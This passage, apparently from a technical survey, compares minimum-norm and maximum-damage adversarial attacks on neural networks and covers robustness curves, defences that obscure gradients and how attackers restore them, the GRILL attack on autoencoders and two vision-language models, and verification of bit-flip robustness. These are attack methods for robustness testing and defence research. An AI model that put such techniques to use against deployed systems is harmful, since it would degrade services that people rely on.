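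Squaring the norm solves this, because s² + c(2 − 100s) is lowest at s = 50c. Setting c = 0.0004 then gives the minimum-norm perturbation, and c = 0.001 gives the maximum-damage perturbation for a budget of 0.05.

Swapping a goal with a limit is an old idea in mathematics. Aravkin, Burke and colleagues (2016), in *Level-set methods for convex optimization*, trace it to the legend of Queen Dido, who had to enclose as much land as possible between a straight line and a curve of fixed length. A semicircle solves both her problem and the reverse one, which is to find the shortest curve that encloses a given area.

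Let V(ε) be the most damage possible with budget ε, and m(d) the smallest norm of a change that causes damage d. If damage means the fall in the cat score, V(ε) = 100ε and m(d) = d/100, so the two functions are inverses. *A perturbation view of level-set methods for convex optimization* (Estrin and Friedlander, 2020) gives the condition for this, which is that every optimal solution must meet the limit exactly. The result doesn't require convexity, so it can apply to deep networks.

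The condition fails when part of the budget adds no damage. Suppose damage is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the smallest change that causes an error has size 0.02. Then V(0.05) = 1, but m(1) = 0.02, not 0.05. A test at 0.05 shows that the classifier can fail, but not that a change of 0.02 is enough.

The smallest harmful perturbation is more informative in this case, because it settles the matter for every budget at once. Let d(x) be its norm for input x, with d(x) = 0 if the classifier is already wrong. Then:

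accuracy under attack at budget ε = share of inputs with d(x) > ε

If the smallest changes that cause errors on five images have sizes 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07, the clean accuracy is 80%. Accuracy falls to 40% at a budget of 0.03 and to 20% at 0.05, and we can calculate both figures from those sizes without running another attack. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the main reason to prefer minimum-norm attacks for testing robustness.

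Their method finds the smallest change that causes an error by working on the maximum-damage problem. It takes a step of projected gradient ascent to make the error as confident as possible within the current ε, then reduces ε if the network's answer is wrong and increases it if the answer is right. These adjustments shrink over time, so the search settles near the boundary. The first guess at ε is the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient. In the cat example that is 2/100 = 0.02, which is already the exact minimum.

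### Robustness–perturbation curves

A robustness–perturbation curve shows a model's accuracy under attack at each perturbation budget. It starts at the clean accuracy and never rises as the budget grows. Biggio and Roli call it a security evaluation curve, and *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed similar curves as a replacement for tests at a single budget.

Two classifiers' curves can cross, so which one appears more robust can depend on the budget tested. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) proved in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that, for any two sets of budgets that don't overlap, they can construct a pair of classifiers in which one is more robust throughout the first set and the other throughout the second.

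They also saw crossings in practice, among small CIFAR-10 classifiers. The table shows error rates under attack for three L∞ budgets:

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Against projected gradient attacks | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| With a robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| For wide margins and against attacks | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| For wide margins in several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

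Training against projected gradient attacks gave the lowest error rate of the four defences at a budget of 1/255 and the highest at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range researchers normally use. Even so, 12 of the 22 recent conference papers that Risse and colleagues checked reported results for only one budget.

The curves can also show that a defence works only up to the budget used in training. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the curves of two defended classifiers bent at about 0.1, which was their training budget. Training may have moved the decision boundary only just beyond that distance.

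For a linear classifier with two classes, an input's distance to the boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by the dual norm of the weights. Changing the norm therefore only stretches the curve, but by a different factor for each classifier, so two curves that cross under one norm may not cross under another.

### Rankings that change with the budget

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used minimum-norm attacks to estimate the curves under four norms for the 20 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers mentioned earlier and for 10 ImageNet classifiers.

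The researchers' pool contains seven search methods. All can look for any error by targeting particular wrong classes, and most can restart from random points. Running everything would take too long, so the researchers used 17 of the classifiers to choose a combination of attacks for each norm. They repeatedly gave more computation to whichever attack improved the curves most per extra query (one forward or backward pass through the network). They then tested the combinations on the 13 remaining defences, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet.

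This table counts the held-out defences on which the 12,000-query combination did at least as well as AutoAttack:

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At the standard budget |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and drew straight lines between the results. This may have introduced small errors, and many of the differences over the whole curve were well under one percentage point. At the standard L∞ budget, AutoAttack was better by 0.2 points on average, so it is still a good choice for the single-budget test it was designed for.

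The defences' rankings changed considerably with the budget, even when AutoAttack was the only attack used. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places over the budgets tested. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two. One classifier led another by 71.1% to 58.9% at the standard L2 budget of 0.5 but fell behind at larger budgets.

These shifts are probably less dramatic than they sound, because most accuracies are close to zero when the budget is very large, so a small difference can move a classifier several places in the ranking. Only one pair changed order beyond the standard L∞ budget, which suggests that most of the L∞ changes happened at smaller budgets.

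Scionis and colleagues rank the classifiers under each norm by dividing the area under each classifier's curve by the area under an ideal curve, which uses the largest distance that any of the classifiers achieved for each image. The classifier that ranked first under L∞ ranked between 13th and 16th of 20 under the other norms.

This score doesn't require choosing a budget, but it gives equal weight to all budgets up to the point where the ideal curve reaches zero. Some of those budgets may allow perturbations large enough to hide what an image shows. The researchers advise people to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

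### What the smallest change leaves out

Multiplying the cat classifier's weights and constant by 10 changes neither its answers nor any distance to the boundary. The robustness–perturbation curve is therefore identical, and minimum-norm results can't distinguish the two classifiers. But the scaled classifier makes far more confident mistakes. With a budget of 0.05, the photograph's score falls from 20 to −30 instead of from 2 to −3, so the loss reaches 30 instead of 3 and the probability of "cat" drops to about one in ten trillion.

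Biggio and Roli argue that attackers would want the mistakes that maximum-damage attacks cause. An attacker who can safely change an input by 0.05 has little reason to stop at 0.02. They consider it a misconception that adversarial changes should be as small as possible, and trace this view to early research on how sensitive networks are to tiny changes.

A confident error is also more likely to persist when pixel values are rounded or the image is given to another network. Carlini and Wagner note that rounding pixels to whole brightness levels slightly weakens an attack, so an image that has barely crossed the boundary could return to the correct side. They found that images made to cause confident errors in an ordinary network also caused errors in one protected by defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities.

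Biggio and Roli give an example from a robot vision system that had to recognize 28 household objects. One defence rejected images whose internal features were unlike those of the training images, but it worked only against small perturbations. When larger perturbations were allowed, the attack could give a bottle of detergent the internal features of a cup, though the picture still looked nothing like a cup. Someone who tested only perturbations that barely caused an error would have overestimated this defence.

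They also object that minimal perturbations give guarantees only for an average perturbation size. This seems too strong, since it applies only when researchers report just the average distance. The full list of distances gives accuracy at every budget, as in the five-image example. Biggio and Roli later co-wrote, with Pintor and colleagues, the paper that recommends minimum-norm attacks for this purpose.

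An autoencoder has no clear point of failure, so a minimum-norm attacker has to decide how far its output must move, and this choice can change which of two autoencoders looks more robust. Suppose the worst perturbation of size ε moves one autoencoder's output by 10ε and another's by 100ε². Moving the output by 0.1 takes a perturbation of 0.01 for the first and about 0.03 for the second, but moving it by 10 takes 1 for the first and about 0.32 for the second. Bit-flip attacks raise the same problem, since researchers want a lot of damage from few flips and have to decide how much damage is enough.

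### Impact and likelihood in control engineering

Control engineers use a similar pair of problems for power grids, water systems and other machinery that depends on signals sent over a network. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews both problems.

A maximum-disruption adversary falsifies signals to harm the system's performance as much as possible without setting off an alarm, so the alarm threshold acts as the budget. In one example, false commands to a water system's pumps pushed the level in one tank far from its target, while the only monitored tank looked normal.

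A minimum-resource adversary tampers with a chosen component and wants to corrupt as few others as possible while avoiding detection. Someone who falsifies a motor's speed reading, for instance, may also have to falsify its torque reading to keep the two consistent. In a standard model of a power network, the minimum ranged from two components for one generator to six for another. Anand and colleagues rate the likelihood of an attack as high for the first generator and low for the second.

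The maximum damage estimates the impact part of an attack's risk, and the size of the smallest change that causes an error estimates the likelihood part, assuming that attackers prefer easy targets. That assumption is reasonable, but an attacker with a strong motive may choose a difficult target anyway.

The minimum-resource adversary looks for the easiest way to change a chosen signal by a set amount, rather than to cause a set amount of damage. Its problem is therefore not exactly the maximum-damage problem with the goal and limit swapped. The easiest attack may be fairly harmless, so an engineer has to calculate its impact separately.

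In some systems, an attacker could do unlimited damage without causing an alarm. *Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems* (2026) rules this out for the networks it studies by also limiting the attack's total energy. It then looks for the monitor locations that minimize the worst-case impact.

### Choosing a formulation

A fixed budget is useful when there is a known limit on what an attacker can change. If an engineer knows that a filter blocks all perturbations above a certain size, they can use a maximum-damage attack to measure directly how much harm the rest could do. This also works for systems whose errors vary in severity.

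Minimum-norm attacks are better when nobody can justify a particular budget, such as when researchers compare classifiers meant for different settings. They measure how much an attacker must change an input to cause an error, and they give the accuracy at every budget. If severity also matters, researchers can run maximum-damage attacks at several budgets and plot the loss or output distance.

The penalty form is useful for searching, but its constant, c, is hard to interpret. Aravkin and colleagues similarly write that, in optimization generally, the three forms are equivalent in a sense but "far from equivalent from a modeling perspective". In the squared version of the cat example, c = 0.001 gives a shift of 0.05. Multiplying the classifier's weights and constant term by 10 raises the shift to 0.5 at the same c, although the classifier is no easier to fool. Comparing networks at equal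 c would therefore be misleading.

A penalty does describe the problem well if changes have a real downside for the attacker. A spammer, for instance, may lose some readers with every word they disguise, and will stop when another change would lose more than it gains. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) studies a general version in which the attacker can rearrange the whole data distribution and is penalized for doing so. If the penalty only limits how far each data point can move, this becomes the fixed-budget problem again.

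## How can anyone know that the damage found is the maximum?

Usually nobody can know this. An attack gives only a lower bound on the maximum. If a search finds a perturbation with a damage of 5, the maximum is at least 5. An upper bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can do more than a stated amount of damage. We know the maximum exactly only if the two bounds are equal.

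If an attack reduces accuracy to 0%, it has done the maximum damage by that measure, and no separate proof of an upper bound is needed. When an attack does little damage, it is harder to tell whether a more damaging one exists, because the network may be robust or the search may have been poor.

### A network with two units

Rectified linear units (ReLUs) are the common units mentioned earlier that output zero up to a threshold: ReLU(t) = max(0, t). Take a network with two of them:

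f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The function f(x) is the absolute value of x, the clean input is 0, and the budget is 1. The damage is the distance the output moves, so the true maximum damage is 1, at δ = 1 or δ = −1.

Gradient ascent from the clean input finds a damage of 0. The slopes of the two units cancel at 0, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves. The same problem occurs in other networks when an attack maximizes the distance from the clean output, because the distance starts at zero, its minimum, where the gradient is zero or undefined. Starting from a random point solves the problem in this network. From δ = 0.1, for example, where the gradient is 1, the search climbs to the true maximum.

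The simplest way to get an upper bound is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. The damage is therefore at most 2. This bound is correct but twice the true value, because the calculation allows both units to output 1 together, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

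### Searches that stop too early

On real networks, local maxima and vanishing cross-entropy gradients can also stop a search early. Restarts, other losses and ensembles of attacks help, but the best result is still a lower bound on the maximum damage. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues built 576 attacks from parts of known ones and described the best result from such a collection as an upper bound on attack performance. That bound covers only the attacks in the collection, and a new attack could do more damage.

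Some defences make the gradient itself useless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways this happens:

- The defence includes a step without a useful gradient. If it rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels, for instance, a tiny change to a pixel usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.
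- The defence alters the input or the network at random, so a gradient from one run may be wrong for the next.
- The defence passes the input through many rounds of computation, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control on its way back.

The harmful perturbations still exist in these cases, and an attacker who knows about the defence can usually get a better gradient. For rounding, the attacker runs the real network forward but computes the gradient as if the rounding step left its input unchanged, which is nearly true. For random defences, averaging the gradient over many runs works. For repeated computation, the attacker can restrict the search to inputs that the extra rounds leave unchanged.

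Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, leaving out those with proofs. Seven relied on misleading gradients. The new attacks reduced the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%, and the seventh to 55%. These figures are for each defence alone, though the inventors of some had combined them with training on attacked images. The other two defences, including the one by Mądry and colleagues, consisted of such training and did not produce misleading gradients.

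The same paper lists signs that a search has failed:

- One step does more damage than many steps.
- An attack that uses no gradients does more damage than one that does.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient search misses.
- A larger budget doesn't lead to more damage.
- The attack still fails on some inputs when there is no limit on the perturbation.

Gradient ascent from 0 in the ReLU example fails the last two checks, because it finds no damage at any budget. One of the earlier attacks on weights fails the first check, because a single step did more damage than a longer search when attacking an object detector with the smallest budget. These checks take little compute and are worth running, but a search can pass all of them and still miss the worst perturbation.

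### Restoring the gradient in autoencoders

Gradients can also be misleading in networks not designed to resist attacks. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues argue that this happens in many autoencoders. Their 2025 attack, GRILL (Gradient Signal Restoration in Ill-Conditioned Layers), is meant to correct this problem, and they tested it on larger autoencoders.

Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches some directions and shrinks others by factors called singular values. The gradient travels back through the same matrices, so the same factors scale it. If a direction has a singular value of 0.01 in three successive layers, the gradient along it shrinks by a factor of a million. Encoders always lose some directions because the code has fewer entries than the image, and training can make the problem worse.

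A small gradient can be an accurate sign of robustness, since a layer that shrinks the gradient also shrinks the effect of a small perturbation. But it is misleading if a larger perturbation would switch on units that respond more strongly, because the search may never reach a perturbation that large.

Let D be the distance between the clean and perturbed outputs, and Dₖ the distance between the clean and perturbed values after layer k. For a network with n layers, GRILL's objective is:

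maximize D · (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ₋₁) over all δ within the budget

Writing S for the sum in brackets, the gradient of this product is:

S · (gradient of D) + D · (gradient of S)

Suppose D = 0.2 with a nearly vanished gradient of (0.0001, 0), and S = 5 with a gradient of (0, 3). The product's gradient is then (0.0005, 0.6), so the search can continue. The gradient of S does not vanish because the gradients of the early layers' distances pass back through only a few matrices. All the distances are zero at the clean input, as in the ReLU example, so the search starts from a little random noise.

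The researchers multiplied S by the output distance D so that D would keep influencing the search. When they removed D and maximized S alone, the attack did less damage on both autoencoders where they tried it. The product probably helps when the gradient of D is weak but not zero, because the factor S then amplifies it. If the gradient of D is exactly zero, multiplying by D changes only the length of the gradient of S, not its direction.

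For each network, the table shows GRILL's gains over the strongest older attack, with and without the code-adjusting defence, alongside the network's singular values. TC-VAE is a VAE that discourages dependence between the entries of its code.

| Autoencoder | Near-zero singular values | Extra damage, no defence | Extra damage, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | in many layers | 38% to 57% | up to 102% |
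| DiffAE | in the last encoder layer | 14% to 16% | up to 15% |
| TC-VAE | none | up to 13% | up to 35% |
| β-VAE | none | about none | up to 78% |
| Masked autoencoder | none | about none | none |

Without the defence, the gains mostly follow the singular values, which supports the explanation. The older attacks' gradients on NVAE and DiffAE were also clustered near zero, while GRILL's were larger and more varied. But GRILL gained on TC-VAE too, and its large gain on the defended β-VAE must have another cause. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues suggest that the defence, which works on the code, interferes more with attacks aimed at the code or the output than with one that also uses earlier layers.

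For NVAE and DiffAE, the old and new attacks used only the encoder, so the "output" in GRILL's formula was presumably the code. Each step of the new attacks took the same amount of computation as a step of the old ones, so computation per step doesn't explain the extra damage.

The researchers also tried GRILL on two models that answer questions about images, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It distorted the answers more than older attacks did when the budget was very small, but the older attacks matched it at larger budgets. A weak search is therefore most likely to make a network look robust when the budget is small. GRILL may also have missed a worse perturbation, so its results are lower bounds on the maximum damage.

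### Proving an upper bound

Interval arithmetic is loose because it forgets how quantities depend on each other. A linear relaxation keeps some of this information by placing straight lines above and below each unit's response. If a ReLU's input t can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then:

ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

In the two-unit network, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when we add the two bounds, so the damage is at most 1. One random restart of gradient ascent found an input with damage of exactly 1, so 1 is the true maximum.

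The relaxation isn't always this accurate. Suppose a network outputs x/2 − ReLU(x), where x lies between −1 and 1, and the attacker wants a high output. The true maximum is 0. To bound the output from above, we need a line below the ReLU, and the usual choices are 0 and x. The bound is then x/2 or −x/2, and either one has a maximum of 0.5.

Splitting the problem closes the gap. If x is negative, the ReLU outputs 0 and the network outputs x/2. If x is positive, the network outputs −x/2. Both outputs are below 0. Branch and bound repeats such splits until the bound is good enough, skipping any branch where the relaxation is already sufficient. With enough splits it finds the exact answer, but 50 undecided units could require up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. Mixed-integer programming, another exact method, represents each unit's state as a variable that is 0 or 1 and uses a general-purpose solver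 for the search.

Lipschitz bounds take much less computation. A network has a Lipschitz constant of M if its output never moves more than M times as far as its input, so the damage with an L2 budget of ε is at most Mε. The smallest valid M is hard to calculate for a whole network, but multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid one. In the two-unit network, turning x into the pair (x, −x) stretches distances by √2, the ReLUs don't stretch them, and adding the two outputs can stretch them by √2 again. The product is 2, although the smallest valid M is 1. If ten layers each contributed an unnecessary factor of √2, the bound would be 32 times too high.

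No method is likely to be both exact and fast on every network. Wurm (2026) reviews the complexity of such problems in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. Deciding whether a ReLU network stays within given output limits for every input in a region is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm can always answer quickly unless P = NP.

Wurm proves that if the parameters can vary instead of the input, the problem becomes as hard as deciding whether statements about polynomials hold for all real numbers, which is probably harder still. Perturbed weights multiply each other, whereas an input perturbation is multiplied only by fixed weights. With two layers, for example, the output (θ₁ + a₁)(θ₂ + a₂)x contains the product a₁a₂. Finding a harmful change to the parameters is therefore hard even for networks without ReLUs, where the corresponding input problem is easy. These are worst-case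 results, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

Researchers compare verification programs in a yearly competition. A typical task is to determine whether any perturbation within a budget changes a classifier's answer on one image, and a program can return a proof that none does or a counterexample. For a continuous damage measure, researchers can test whether the damage ever exceeds a threshold and keep lowering the threshold until the proof fails.

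According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winning program combines linear relaxations with branch and bound, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. The time limits for a benchmark's questions can total at most six hours, which allows an average of 3.6 minutes each for 100 questions. The report still calls neural network verification an open problem.

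Even a valid proof may not exactly describe the network as it runs on a computer. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so an output very close to a class boundary may fall on the other side. Organizers of earlier competitions tolerated small violations of the limits. One verifier could then prove that no harmful input existed while another submitted a harmful input slightly over the budget, and in principle both could count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required counterexamples to stay within the input budget, with no tolerance.

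### Autoencoders with a guaranteed margin

Barrett and colleagues used Lipschitz bounds to build VAEs whose robustness they could guarantee before training. This guarantee holds for perturbations of any size, unlike the approximate margin that Camuto and colleagues derived.

Suppose the decoder has a Lipschitz constant of a and the encoder's mean has a constant of b, and the code's standard deviation σ is fixed. A perturbation δ moves the mean code by at most b‖δ‖, and the decoder stretches any distance between codes by at most a. From this and Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability, the researchers derive a limit on the chance that two reconstructions differ by more than r:

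chance ≤ a²(b²‖δ‖² + 4‖σ‖²)/r²

If the reconstructions must stay within r of each other with a probability above q, solving for ‖δ‖ gives a margin R that is safe for every image:

R ≥ √((1 − q)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b

The researchers built the encoder and decoder from three-layer networks with 512 units per hidden layer and trained them on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They set each layer's Lipschitz constant. Constants between about 5 and 10 for the whole encoder or decoder were useful. Lower ones degraded the reconstructions too much, and higher ones left the VAE about as vulnerable as an ordinary one.

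With r = 8, q = 0.5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, all values from their experiments, the formula guarantees a margin of 0.22 if both constants are 5 and 0.05 if both are 10. These margins are small. A perturbation of norm 0.22, spread evenly over an MNIST image, changes each of the 784 pixels by less than 0.01. The tolerance r = 8 is much larger, and allows a reconstruction to move by about 0.29 at every pixel.

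The maximum-damage attack gave the other bound. For a margin, the roles of the two methods are reversed, so the certificate gives a lower bound on the safe distance and a successful attack gives an upper bound. The attack's estimates were above the certified margins in every case, as they should be. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may often be relatively loose. The true margin could be anywhere between the two estimates, and the attack may have overestimated it by missing the worst perturbation.

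### Certificates against bit flips

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) present BFAVerifier in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*. They describe it as the first program that can prove that a quantized network has no damaging bit flip. It checks whether flipping up to a set number of bits in any one parameter can change the network's answer, either on a single input or anywhere in a region around it.

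BFAVerifier replaces a parameter with an interval that covers all the values it could take after a flip, so it doesn't have to check every possible flip separately. For example, flipping one bit of the 8-bit integer 50 can give −78 or various values from 18 to 114. The program treats the negative and positive values separately and propagates each range through the network with linear relaxations. If the correct class always keeps the highest score, the parameter is safe. Otherwise, the program halves the range and tries again.

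This first stage took about 15 hours of GPU time on a set of 8-bit tests, compared with 488 hours for checking the flips separately, and it proved nearly the same parameters safe. It can't prove that a parameter is vulnerable, because the relaxation may be too loose, so the parameters it leaves unproven include every vulnerable one and perhaps some safe ones. The second stage determines which of these are vulnerable by mixed-integer programming, with a 0-or-1 variable for each possible flip. Someone who wants to protect the network can also stop after the first stage and protect all the unproven parameters, which are often a tiny share of the total.

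Zhang and colleagues set a limit of one hour per question. BFAVerifier answered all 2,160 questions about 12 handwritten-digit classifiers, which had 8,000 to 52,000 parameters each. The table shows the results for harder cases. The aircraft networks recommend manoeuvres to avoid collisions, and the two digit classifiers have hidden layers of 100 units each.

| Networks | Questions | No harmful flip | Harmful flip found | Out of time |
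|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Digits, 110,000 parameters | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| Digits, 130,000 parameters | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

BFAVerifier found a harmful bit flip for most of the questions about the aircraft networks. The digit classifiers were much more robust, but proving this was slow. The first stage took about 12 minutes for a single image and about 34 minutes for a small region around an image. With 4-bit weights and the largest region, BFAVerifier ran out of time on 39 of 120 questions. Allowing up to four hours settled some of the unanswered questions.

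Here a flip counts as harmful if it changes the network's answer on a single input, or on at least one input in the region. That is much less damage than the collapse in accuracy that most bit-flip attackers want, so a network that fails this test may still work well on other inputs. To certify accuracy over a whole dataset, one would have to repeat the proof for every image or develop a different method.

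The researchers tested the first stage on samples of parameters from networks with up to 6 million parameters, but they report complete results only for networks with up to 130,000. ResNet-18 has about 90 times that many parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter language model has about 60,000 times that many. The method also depends on quantization. A single bit flip can change a floating-point weight so much that Zhang and colleagues consider it more practical to look for attacks on floating-point networks than to prove them safe.

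Allowing flips in several parameters at once makes the problem far larger. The biggest network with complete results has more than 8 billion pairs of parameters, and the researchers leave how to group them for future work. The attack that ruined an 8-bit ResNet-18 used 13 flips, so a certificate covering one parameter at a time wouldn't have ruled it out, even if the network had been small enough to verify.
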